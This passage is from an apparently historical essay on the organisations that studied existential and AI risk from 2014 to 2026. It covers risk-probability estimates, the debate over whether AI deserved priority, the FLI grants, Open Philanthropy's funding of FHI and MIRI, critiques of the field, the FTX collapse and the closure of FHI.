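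These figures count mentions, so they don't measure money or effort. An organisation with one page about AI counts as much as one with a team of researchers. Pamlin and Armstrong also coded generously. If a publication discussed nuclear weapons, they usually recorded it as mentioning nuclear war, even if the discussion might have been about a single bomb.

The choice of organisations biased the count for AI in both directions. Organisations that worked on only one danger were not eligible, which excluded MIRI and lowered the count for AI. This rule also lowered the counts for pandemics and climate change, which had many more specialists. The search phrases, such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", favoured AI. Pamlin and Armstrong noted that people who used "existential risk" in this sense had mostly read Bostrom, and such people were unusually likely to be interested in AI.

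They also reprinted a chart from Bostrom showing that in 2012 there were far fewer academic papers on human extinction than on dung beetles. This is poor evidence of neglect, because a paper on nuclear winter or influenza may be relevant to human survival without using the phrase "human extinction". Pamlin and Armstrong made a similar objection and concluded that the true amount of work was difficult to assess.

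The World Economic Forum's reports were the best-known surveys of global risks, and they gave AI little or no attention. The Forum asked respondents to rate each danger from 1 to 4 for impact and for likelihood over the next ten years, without defining the ratings. Such a survey can show what worries business leaders, but it tends to miss dangers more than ten years away.

### The probabilities in the "12 Risks" study

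Pamlin and Armstrong also collected estimates of how likely each danger was, giving two figures where they could. The first is the chance of passing the "infinite threshold", beyond which society is so unstable that it might never recover. For pandemics and ecological collapse, they set this threshold at about two billion people dead or suffering. The second is the chance of an "infinite impact", their term for extinction or a collapse with no recovery. Both figures cover 100 years, except for climate change, where they cover 200. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first, which gives the chance that a disaster that passes the threshold becomes permanent.

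| Danger | Passing the threshold | Infinite impact | Chance that it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | Nearly certain |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 1 in 50 |
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% | 1 in 500 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | About 1 in 77 |
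| Natural pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | About 1 in 67 |

They gave ecological catastrophe a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the threshold but did not estimate the chance of an infinite impact. They gave no figures for the collapse of the global economic and political system or for bad global governance.

The study's estimates for AI range from no danger at all to a probability of infinite impact 1,000 times that of climate change. Because the range includes zero and has no central estimate, it cannot show where AI belongs in the ranking. Pamlin, who wrote the chapter on probabilities, explained that less was known about AI than about any of the other dangers, because nobody could describe the steps from the computers of the day to a machine that could end civilisation. The only estimates came from a small group, many of whom had "a passion for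 AI". FHI's own survey of experts fits this description, since many of its answers came from people at AGI conferences.

The other figures are not much firmer, except the one for asteroids, which astronomers can observe and count. Pamlin and Armstrong called the numbers placeholders and expected some to change by orders of magnitude. Some are hard to reconcile. In the table, a natural pandemic is 500 times less likely to become permanent than a disaster from synthetic biology, which would probably also be a pandemic. Pamlin explained the low figure by noting that a disease leaves buildings and machines intact, but an engineered disease would too. An engineered pathogen might be deadlier than any natural one, though the study does not show that this accounts for a factor of 500.

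The figures also differ greatly from those in FHI's 2008 poll. The study's estimates for an infinite impact are 200 times lower for nuclear war and 500 times lower for nanotechnology than the poll's medians for extinction, even though an infinite impact also includes permanent collapse. For AI, the poll's median of 5 per cent is in the middle of the study's range. AI therefore stands out in the study partly because the estimates for the other dangers fell so far. People had better evidence about those dangers, but no comparable evidence that might have raised or lowered the estimate for AI.

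The study was also not independent of the institutes most worried about AI. Armstrong wrote the chapter describing the twelve dangers, Baum helped develop the method for choosing them, and one of the two workshops took place at FHI. Seven of the 23 other people Pamlin and Armstrong thanked for their contributions worked at FHI.

### Whether AI deserved priority

Shulman argued for focusing on AI because a nuclear winter fades, while a hostile machine grows more capable. His argument rests on the last column of the table, since the chance of an existential catastrophe is the chance that a disaster happens multiplied by the chance that it is permanent. Armstrong similarly wrote in the study that extremely intelligent AI was unusual in being more likely to cause extinction than to cause a smaller disaster.

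The argument can hold even if an AI catastrophe is unlikely. If such a catastrophe would almost certainly be permanent, on the study's figures a one in 10,000 chance of it happening this century would match the existential risk from climate change, and a one in 20,000 chance would match that from nuclear war. But these comparisons assume that civilisations would nearly always recover from the other disasters. If a nuclear war that passed the threshold had a one in ten chance of causing permanent collapse, instead of one in 1,000, its existential risk would be 0.5 per cent, and the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be at least one in 200 to match it.

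Sceptics could reply that nobody had any basis for choosing between one in 200 and one in a million. Pamlin acknowledged that people disagreed about whether AI of the relevant kind was even possible. Shulman warned that published estimates of existential risk are probably too high on average, because people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it. His best answer to the sceptics is a point he made to GiveWell, that ultra-low estimates of risk often depend on strong assumptions in a model. Anyone who put the danger from AI at one in a million would also have needed an argument for that number.

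A more practical objection is that there may be nothing useful to do about even a large risk. The judge Richard Posner thought the risk from AI was potentially severe but distant, and he recommended only research until the technology was closer or the situation clearer. This was close to what the institutes were doing in 2014, which was almost all research and publicity. The disagreement was about how much research the problem deserved and whether any of it would still be relevant when AGI arrived.

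Experience with other risks offered little guidance on how to spend money on AI risk. Shulman noted that governments could reduce the danger from asteroids by spending more on known methods, and that a badly designed policy would not make an impact more likely. Governments already spent billions of dollars a year on nuclear risks, so extra money might achieve less, and some policies could backfire. Hardly anyone was working on AI risk, so one more researcher might make a large difference. But there was no proven method to spend more on, and Karnofsky had argued two years earlier that the best-known organisation in the field was more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it.

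Staff at GiveWell were divided too. Alexander Berger, who wrote its June 2014 post on possible focus areas, ranked AI third, after biosecurity and research on climate engineering, and was not confident that it should be even that high. Most academic researchers in AI did not seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a serious danger, and he was generally inclined to accept the majority view of experts. But he had not seen any rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers that justified their lack of concern, so he did not dismiss the subject. He suggested paying for such an assessment, which he thought would be valuable even if it showed that the majority was right.

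Karnofsky added a note saying he was now considerably more enthusiastic about the cause. He accepted that most experts saw little to prepare for, but considered the stakes large enough to justify some work with a low chance of success. He wanted well-funded, full-time efforts with substantial help from mainstream computer scientists, and still believed none existed. He suspected that researchers were inactive because nobody had looked carefully, not because they had good grounds for confidence.

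Berger's proposal was the most sensible next step under either view. An assessment would have cost very little compared with what Good Ventures could spend, and it would have tested Karnofsky's suspicion directly. It could have shown whether experts' confidence rested on reasons that outsiders had missed, though it would not have settled when AGI would arrive.

### What AI researchers did themselves

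AI researchers had already attempted such an assessment once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers to consider their field's long-term future. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, a site chosen to recall the 1975 conference where biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA.

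Most members of the AAAI panel were sceptical that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. They recommended telling the public why experts were not worried. They also saw a need for research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to avoid surprises. They spent much of their time on nearer-term problems such as criminal uses of AI, privacy and legal responsibility.

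This is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought in 2009, but weaker evidence that they were right, because their published report was brief and gave little of the reasoning behind its conclusions. Berger could therefore still say five years later that nobody had made the case in public.

A more alarming view reached a much larger audience in May 2014, when the British newspaper *The Independent* published the article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They began with the science fiction film *Transcendence* and warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They said the world was responding as if a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in a few decades and people had simply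 told it to call on arrival.

The comparison assumes that the visitors are superior and certain to arrive, which is what the sceptics doubted. The article offered no estimate of the risk and no technical argument that Bostrom or Yudkowsky had not already made. It mattered because of who had signed it. Hawking was perhaps the most famous scientist alive, and Russell had co-written the standard university textbook on AI, so readers could no longer assume that only outsiders were worried. But Russell was the only one of the four who worked in the field.

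Hawking and his co-authors complained that there was little serious research on these problems outside a few non-profit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. They had an interest in recommending these institutes, since Tegmark had just helped to found FLI, and Hawking and Russell advised CSER.

In December 2014 Stanford University announced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had proposed and he and his wife Mary funded. A standing committee would appoint a new panel every five years to report on AI and its effects on society, and the endowment was meant to fund this work for at least a century. Horvitz drew up 18 topics for the study. Most were about subjects such as law, the economy, privacy and war, but one was the loss of control of AI systems.

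## New money and new critics, 2015 to 2022

FLI held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It led within two weeks to a gift of $10 million, more than six times what the institutes had spent on advanced AI in all of 2014. Over the next seven years FHI, CSER, MIRI and FLI all grew, and AI took up more of their work. They also drew critics, including some of their own staff, who objected to the field's priorities and its small number of donors.

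### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Tallinn paid for the conference, and 79 people took part. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Most sessions dealt with jobs, law and when human-level AI might arrive. Another, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", included Bostrom, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel. The organising committee included Stuart Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier, and Eric Horvitz, whose AAAI panel had mostly dismissed such fears in 2009.

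The open letter from the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for research on making AI do what people want, as well as on making it more capable. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 expert signatures on 11 January. By the end of the year more than 8,600 people had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known neural network researchers.

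The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, so signing it does not show that someone feared either. LeCun, who signed it, has long dismissed such fears. The omission was useful because computer scientists could now work on safety without accepting Bostrom's conclusions.

### The 37 grants

CSER (2015) reported Musk's gift on 15 January. FLI invited proposals, and nearly 300 applicants asked for about $105 million. On 1 July it announced 37 winners (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk's money covered $6 million of this round, and the Open Philanthropy Project added $1,186,000. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives a total of $7.1 million, although the grants it lists add up to $6.7 million.

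| Type of grant | Number | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76 million | $342,727 to Stuart Russell, on aligning AI with human values |
| Research centre | 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom, for a centre on AI strategy |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | $180,000 to Wendell Wallach at Yale, on the control of autonomous machines |

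Most of the projects were technical. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarises them:

- Owain Evans at Oxford wanted software to infer what people value from what they do. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best means to their ends, so a program that watched someone put off a tax return might conclude that the person did not want to finish it. Evans planned to allow for procrastination, impulse and plain mistakes.
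- Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University studied systems that meet situations their designers never imagined. He wanted them to notice this, rule out unsafe actions first and ask a person for help.
- Paul Christiano, by then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study a machine that does what its human operator would have told it to do if consulted. The machine might predict the operator wrongly, or the task might be too complicated for the operator to judge.
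- Seth Baum received $100,000 to apply fault trees, GCRI's method for accidental nuclear war, to the ways people might build a superintelligence. He and Tony Barrett published a model in 2017, which they offered as a foundation for later quantitative work.

The organisations already studying these risks in 2014 received just under a third of the money. FHI and CSER shared the grant for the centre. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) gives the grant's value in pounds. MIRI got $250,000 for its own research and $49,310 for AI Impacts, and Evans, who worked at FHI, got $227,212. Most of the rest went to university computer scientists, whom Karnofsky had wanted to involve the year before.

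Open Philanthropy was pleased with the winners but found faults in the process. FLI had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so it could not spend it all if it chose any project that lasted only a year or two. FLI also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had kept some leading institutions from submitting strong proposals. It thought this might explain why the winners did little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Only one of the 37 titles mentions a deep network, so the grants did little to fill the gap in deep learning research that the institutes had left in 2014.

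### CSER and the Leverhulme Centre

CSER hired its first postdoctoral researchers in 2015, using a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation and its share of FLI's money. Its first large project, Managing Extreme Technological Risks, studied how to evaluate such risks, how to spot them early and how scientists' working culture affects the precautions they take. AI was only one of the technologies it covered. CSER's research remained broader than FHI's and later included volcanoes, climate change and biological threats.

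In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust promised £10 million over ten years for a separate Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Huw Price became its academic director. Its subjects included the effects of AI on democracy and how to make algorithms transparent. In 2019 it ran a competition in which AI systems took tests designed for animals.

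The same university and some of the same people had struggled to find even £84,000 to start CSER. AI was evidently easier to fund than catastrophic risk in general, although it helped that the new centre, unlike CSER, could offer to study a technology's benefits as well as its dangers.

### FHI's unrestricted money

In 2014, managers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) complained that academic grants steered their research. Open Philanthropy largely solved this problem in 2017 by giving FHI £1,620,452 in general support. FHI put most of the money into unrestricted reserves, which let it hire good people without waiting for a large academic grant.

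In 2018, Open Philanthropy offered FHI a much larger award of up to £13.4 million over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. The full amount would be about £4.5 million a year, more than six times FHI's whole budget in 2014. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called the award the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Open Philanthropy's database lists eight grants to FHI, worth about $20.4 million altogether.

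The money paid for three main groups:

- A programme on the governance of AI, led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, studied how governments and companies should manage the technology. It left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme gave people early in their careers time to explore FHI's subjects before they specialised.
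- A biosecurity group began with Piers Millett, whom FHI had hired with an earlier Open Philanthropy grant.

Open Philanthropy shared FHI's interests and employed some of its former staff. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 award for Open Philanthropy, had been an FHI researcher. Daniel Dewey had also worked at FHI, and he helped FLI run its grants competition before becoming Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI. Some overlap was hard to avoid because few outsiders knew the work well enough to judge it, but FHI's main donor was getting some of its advice from former FHI staff.

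### Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI

Open Philanthropy was much more critical of MIRI. In 2016 MIRI chose five recent results for review, most of them on logical uncertainty. Eight academics and four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the papers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

The reviewers found most of the MIRI work they reviewed "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers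 more dismissive of the subject.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the reviews were weak evidence against the work, but MIRI also had no way to show an outsider that the work was good. Open Philanthropy accepted that its judgement was uncertain. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year, but gave $500,000 for one year. The grant was partly to recognise that MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail. MIRI (2016) welcomed it as its largest grant so far.

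One of the five results, "Logical induction", changed the funder's mind. The paper, which MIRI published in September 2016, treats beliefs about mathematics like prices in a market. Suppose a share pays $1 if a digit of π that nobody has calculated turns out to be 7. A sensible price is about 10 cents, since there are ten possible digits. MIRI's standard for good reasoning is that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited sum. MIRI described a procedure that meets this standard, but it is far too slow to use.

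A respected machine-learning researcher reviewed the result very favourably, and in October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It added $2,652,500 in 2019 and about $7.7 million in 2020. By then, the Agent Foundations programme that had worried the reviewers was no longer MIRI's main effort.

### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private by default. MIRI had started several projects the year before, some involving a lot of programming, to look for a way to build AI that people could understand better than a trained neural network. He feared that any real insight might help others build dangerous systems sooner. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to decide whether each idea was safe to publish.

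The first reason makes sense if the work succeeds, because a better understanding of intelligence could speed up AI as well as make it safer. But secrecy kept other researchers from finding mistakes or building on the results. Outside reviewers like those Open Philanthropy had used in 2016 could not check most of the new work, so donors had to rely largely on their own opinion of the people doing it.

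Two years later MIRI admitted that progress had been slower than it had hoped. Soares said in December 2020 that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the main projects to keep concentrating on them. MIRI let some staff go and looked for a new plan, and in 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he expected humanity to fail to solve the problem in time. Because little of the research is public, outsiders can't tell whether the idea was wrong or MIRI was a poor place to pursue it. The failure of these projects later led MIRI to turn to policy.

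### Buterin's gift and the balance between risks

FLI received its largest gift in May 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. The makers of a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu had sent him half of all its coins without asking him. He gave part of them to FLI, and their sale raised about $665 million. FLI announced a $25 million grants programme that July. Buterin also gave MIRI about $4.4 million in May, and an anonymous donor gave it another $15.6 million in cryptocurrency.

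The older organisations that worked on single dangers could still attract more money from Open Philanthropy than MIRI did. The UPMC Center for Health Security, which had returned to Johns Hopkins University, was awarded $16 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security* (2017). It received another $19.5 million in 2019, according to Good Ventures' *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*. Good Ventures' *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* records $6 million for the biosecurity programme at Turner and Nunn's old organisation.

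| Recipient of Open Philanthropy's money | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Mainly AI | $55 million (2019) |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Pandemics and biological weapons | $35.5 million (2017 and 2019) |
| OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory | AI | $30 million (2017) |
| FHI | AI, biosecurity and general questions | $20.4 million (to 2021) |
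| MIRI | AI | About $14.6 million (2016 to 2020) |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Biosecurity | $6 million (2017) |
| Rutgers University | Nuclear winter | About $3 million (2017) |

The table lists only some of the funder's grants. Excluding FHI, whose money covered several subjects, AI received about $100 million in these grants, biology $41.5 million and nuclear war $3 million. Most of the AI money went to two organisations that did not exist in 2014.

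AI was the favourite cause of a few donors who compared catastrophic risks, but a minor one for philanthropy as a whole. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that people spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. That is more than 30 times the figure for 2014, although the two estimates use different methods. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that all philanthropic giving on climate change in 2020 was between $6 billion and $10 billion, at least 120 times as much. Nuclear policy was losing support. Its largest private funder, the MacArthur Foundation, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

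### Whose values and whose money

In December 2021, two insiders, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER, made the most thorough criticism of the field. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated research on existential risk. According to this approach, humanity's future is valuable mainly because advanced technology could allow vast numbers of excellent lives, and people today have a duty to protect that prospect.

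Cremer and Kemp's first objection was that anyone who uses Bostrom's definition has already accepted his view about which futures are good, since even a peaceful world counts as a catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. They wanted researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from how bad that would be. They also thought the field should look less at single hazards and more at what makes societies vulnerable to any of them.

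The second objection is that the people who hold these values are few and unusual, yet their conclusions affect everyone. If almost any sacrifice is small compared with the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, extreme measures can seem justified. In 2019 Bostrom published a paper that considered worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that would let one person destroy a city. He did not recommend it outright, but Cremer and Kemp wanted democratic control over such choices.

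A 2019 study by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber partly supports them. Only about a quarter of participants given a version of Parfit's comparison agreed with him that the last step, to extinction, was the worse one. About three quarters agreed when told that the survivors of the lesser catastrophe would go on to a very long and much better future. Most people do not start from the field's view, but many share it once they accept its hopes for the future, which is the part Cremer and Kemp disputed.

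Defenders replied that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on these values. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued from duties to the past and to people now alive, as well as from the size of the future. Counting only people now alive, a 1 per cent chance of an event that kills eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which supports his argument. This is a good answer to the charge that the subject rests on one philosophy, but the field's priorities still depend heavily on the size of the future.

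The third objection was to concentrated funding. In an online post about the paper, Cremer and Kemp wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important donors. They named nobody, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Critics could reply that the paper was published and that both had jobs at the institutes they criticised. However, researchers may avoid offending a donor without being asked, and in so small a field a refusal from one funder could end a project. Open Philanthropy's published doubts about MIRI show that a dominant funder can be candid and critical, but that candour does not give the researchers it turns down another source of money.

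### Present harms

Other critics thought the field should worry about existing AI systems instead of future ones. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. The program had wrongly rated 45 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risks, compared with 23 per cent of the white defendants who did not. The following month Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that a superintelligent predator might be the greatest danger for affluent white men, but that AI was already harming people who faced discrimination.

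FLI's first grants give this criticism some support. No project had discrimination in its title. But FLI did not ignore nearer problems. Four projects on weapons, legal liability, jobs and financial markets received about $530,000, or 8 per cent of the total, and FLI also organised an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

The harms Crawford described were real and better documented than anything Bostrom feared. But this does not show that work on distant risks caused the neglect of present harms, since Musk and Buterin might not have given the same money to research on biased algorithms. Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that researchers studying present harms and those studying distant risks needed much of the same work, because a system whose reasoning people can inspect is easier to check for both racial bias and dangerous goals.

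Later evidence on public opinion favours this reply. In experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2025, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read news about AI. Stories about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments did not test whether the two subjects compete for legislators' time or researchers' careers, where competition is more likely.

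### Whether the probabilities mean anything

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six. He gave unaligned AI one in ten, engineered pandemics one in thirty and nuclear war one in a thousand. These figures express how strongly he believed in each outcome after studying it and were not calculated from historical records. He expected them to be right only to within a factor of about three.

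Critics doubted that such numbers were more than their author's opinion. Experience can hardly correct them, because survival would change them little and extinction would leave nobody to revise them. Suppose one person puts the risk of human extinction from AI over a century at 10 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and an observer thinks them equally likely to be right. Humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century on the first view and a 99 per cent chance on the second. If it survives, the observer should give the first view a probability of 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent, which is only two points lower than a century earlier.

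The usual defence of numerical risk estimates is that people must decide how much to spend on reducing a risk, and even a decision to spend nothing depends on a belief about how large it is. A number at least lets others see that belief and argue with it. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new donor, published its own estimate of a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI if AGI arrived by 2070, and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change the estimate substantially.

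In a tournament that year, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. They exchanged arguments for months and had incentives to persuade each other, but this did not settle their disagreement. At the end, the median expert gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their figure seriously, but they had also given only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts had given 8.6 per cent. The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics does not mean they are wrong about extinction, but it weakens the case for trusting forecasters whose skill comes from other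 subjects.

The estimates are therefore useful for showing where people disagree and for rejecting claims that a danger is certain or impossible, but they are too imprecise to rank risks of similar size. A donor who chooses AI safety over biosecurity because one in ten is three times one in thirty is relying on a difference within Ord's own margin of error.

### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund never awarded its prize. The fund was part of the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who supported effective altruism. Beckstead had left Open Philanthropy to run it. When it opened in February 2022, it planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had committed about $132 million, much of it to work on AI and pandemics, and people had started organisations and left jobs because they expected more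 funding.

FTX ran out of money in November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from its customers. Beckstead and his colleagues resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would be unable to honour many of its commitments. Grants already paid were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's creditors can sometimes recover gifts it made. Effective Ventures, the charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed a year later to return about $27 million.

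FHI, CSER and MIRI survived because their main support came from elsewhere. But other large donors also lost wealth in 2022. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and shares in Facebook's parent company, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, lost nearly two thirds of their value. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and effective altruism while it worked out how much it could afford. Organisations that had lost one funder were therefore applying to another that was becoming more cautious.

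Cremer and Kemp had warned about concentrated funding eleven months earlier, mainly because it affected what researchers felt able to say. FTX's collapse within a week added a financial reason for the same concern. Academic funders had been slow and restrictive, but none had collapsed so suddenly.

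## What the organisations had become by December 2026

The Skoll Global Threats Fund closed at the end of 2017. FHI closed in April 2024 with a large part of its biggest grant unspent; FTX's collapse had not bankrupted it. The other main organisations of 2014 were still operating, but MIRI had largely switched from mathematics to politics, and FLI had become a campaigning group.

| Organisation | Outcome | Main work in 2026, or what became of it |
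|---|---|---|
| FHI | Closed, April 2024 | Staff moved to other institutes, companies and start-ups |
| MIRI | Changed purpose | Policy work and public argument for an international halt to AI development |
| FLI | Active, more political | Campaigns, grades for AI companies, advice to governments |
| CSER | Active | Research on many catastrophic risks at Cambridge |
| GCRI | Active, still small | Risk analysis, with AI and nuclear war prominent |
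| Global Challenges Foundation | Active | Reports on catastrophic risks and world governance |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Active | Magazine and Doomsday Clock |
| Foresight Institute | Active, changed emphasis | Grants and workshops, many on AI safety |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Active online | Articles and advisory boards, little research |
| IEET | Active | Journal and commentary |
| Skoll Global Threats Fund | Closed, end of 2017 | Its pandemic programme became a separate organisation |
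| Open Philanthropy | Renamed, November 2025 | Grants, as Coefficient Giving |

### The closure of FHI

Shortly before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, more than three times as many as in 2014. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from raising money or hiring. FHI was particularly vulnerable to a hiring freeze because it gave people contracts of only two or three years. It did this so that it could take chances on unusual candidates, and Sandberg estimates that it offered to extend only about 30 per cent of the contracts. Unable to replace the people who left, FHI shrank steadily, and by June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

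In a closing statement on its website, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. According to Sandberg, after a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could use the money. They jokingly adopted this amount of work as a unit, "the Oxford". He also says that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose subject was not philosophy, and that the AI governance group became independent in 2021 partly to escape the faculty's rules.

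The journalist Tom Ough describes a case where the delays affected people outside Oxford in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Early in the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of second waves, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Most universities expect grants to pay for their own staff, but this grant would have paid outside software engineers. Accepting it proved too difficult, and the extension never happened.

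The faculty had complaints too. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI, later wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". These offences were trivial, but the faculty also valued papers in leading philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world, wherever they appeared. By the end FHI had outgrown the faculty, and most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers.

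Oxford has never explained the decision in detail. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that it had been difficult, and thanked the researchers for an important contribution (*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*). The university told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom says it told him that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage FHI. That reason is consistent with both sides' accounts, because a grant that required 308 emails made work for the people who had to answer them.

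### Scandal, management and failed rescues

Much of the press coverage focused on an email Bostrom had written in 1996, in which he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and quoted a racial slur. In January 2023 he learned that somebody was about to publish the email, and he released it himself with an apology. Émile Torres, the critic who had found it, took it as evidence that longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-run future is a key moral priority, had its roots in eugenics. Oxford suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

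The hiring freeze was already more than two years old when the email came out, so the email cannot explain how the conflict began. The disgrace of Sam Bankman-Fried, which Cherwell also mentioned, cannot explain it either, because FTX did not fail until November 2022. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The email may still have made FHI harder to save. For seven months the institute had no director who could negotiate for it, and staff told Ough that the university would not discuss its future with anyone else. The faculty made its decision on contracts only a few months after Bostrom returned.

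FHI had also damaged its own position. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought this set FHI back by about a year. FHI also annoyed Oxford by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

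Senior staff considered having a chief executive take over management while Bostrom directed research. They also considered moving the whole institute to a college, to the Faculty of Physics or out of Oxford. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to Physics. Bostrom called the institute's end "a death by bureaucracy" in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted. After FHI closed, he said he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020.

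The Global Priorities Institute, a similar centre in the same faculty, also closed, at the end of July 2025. Ough had earlier pointed out that it had survived when FHI had not, perhaps because its work looked more like ordinary academic research, which suggested that FHI's unusual habits were the main problem. The two closures may have had different causes, but conventional research and good relations with a faculty were evidently not enough to secure such a centre a permanent place at Oxford.

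### Where FHI's people and subjects went

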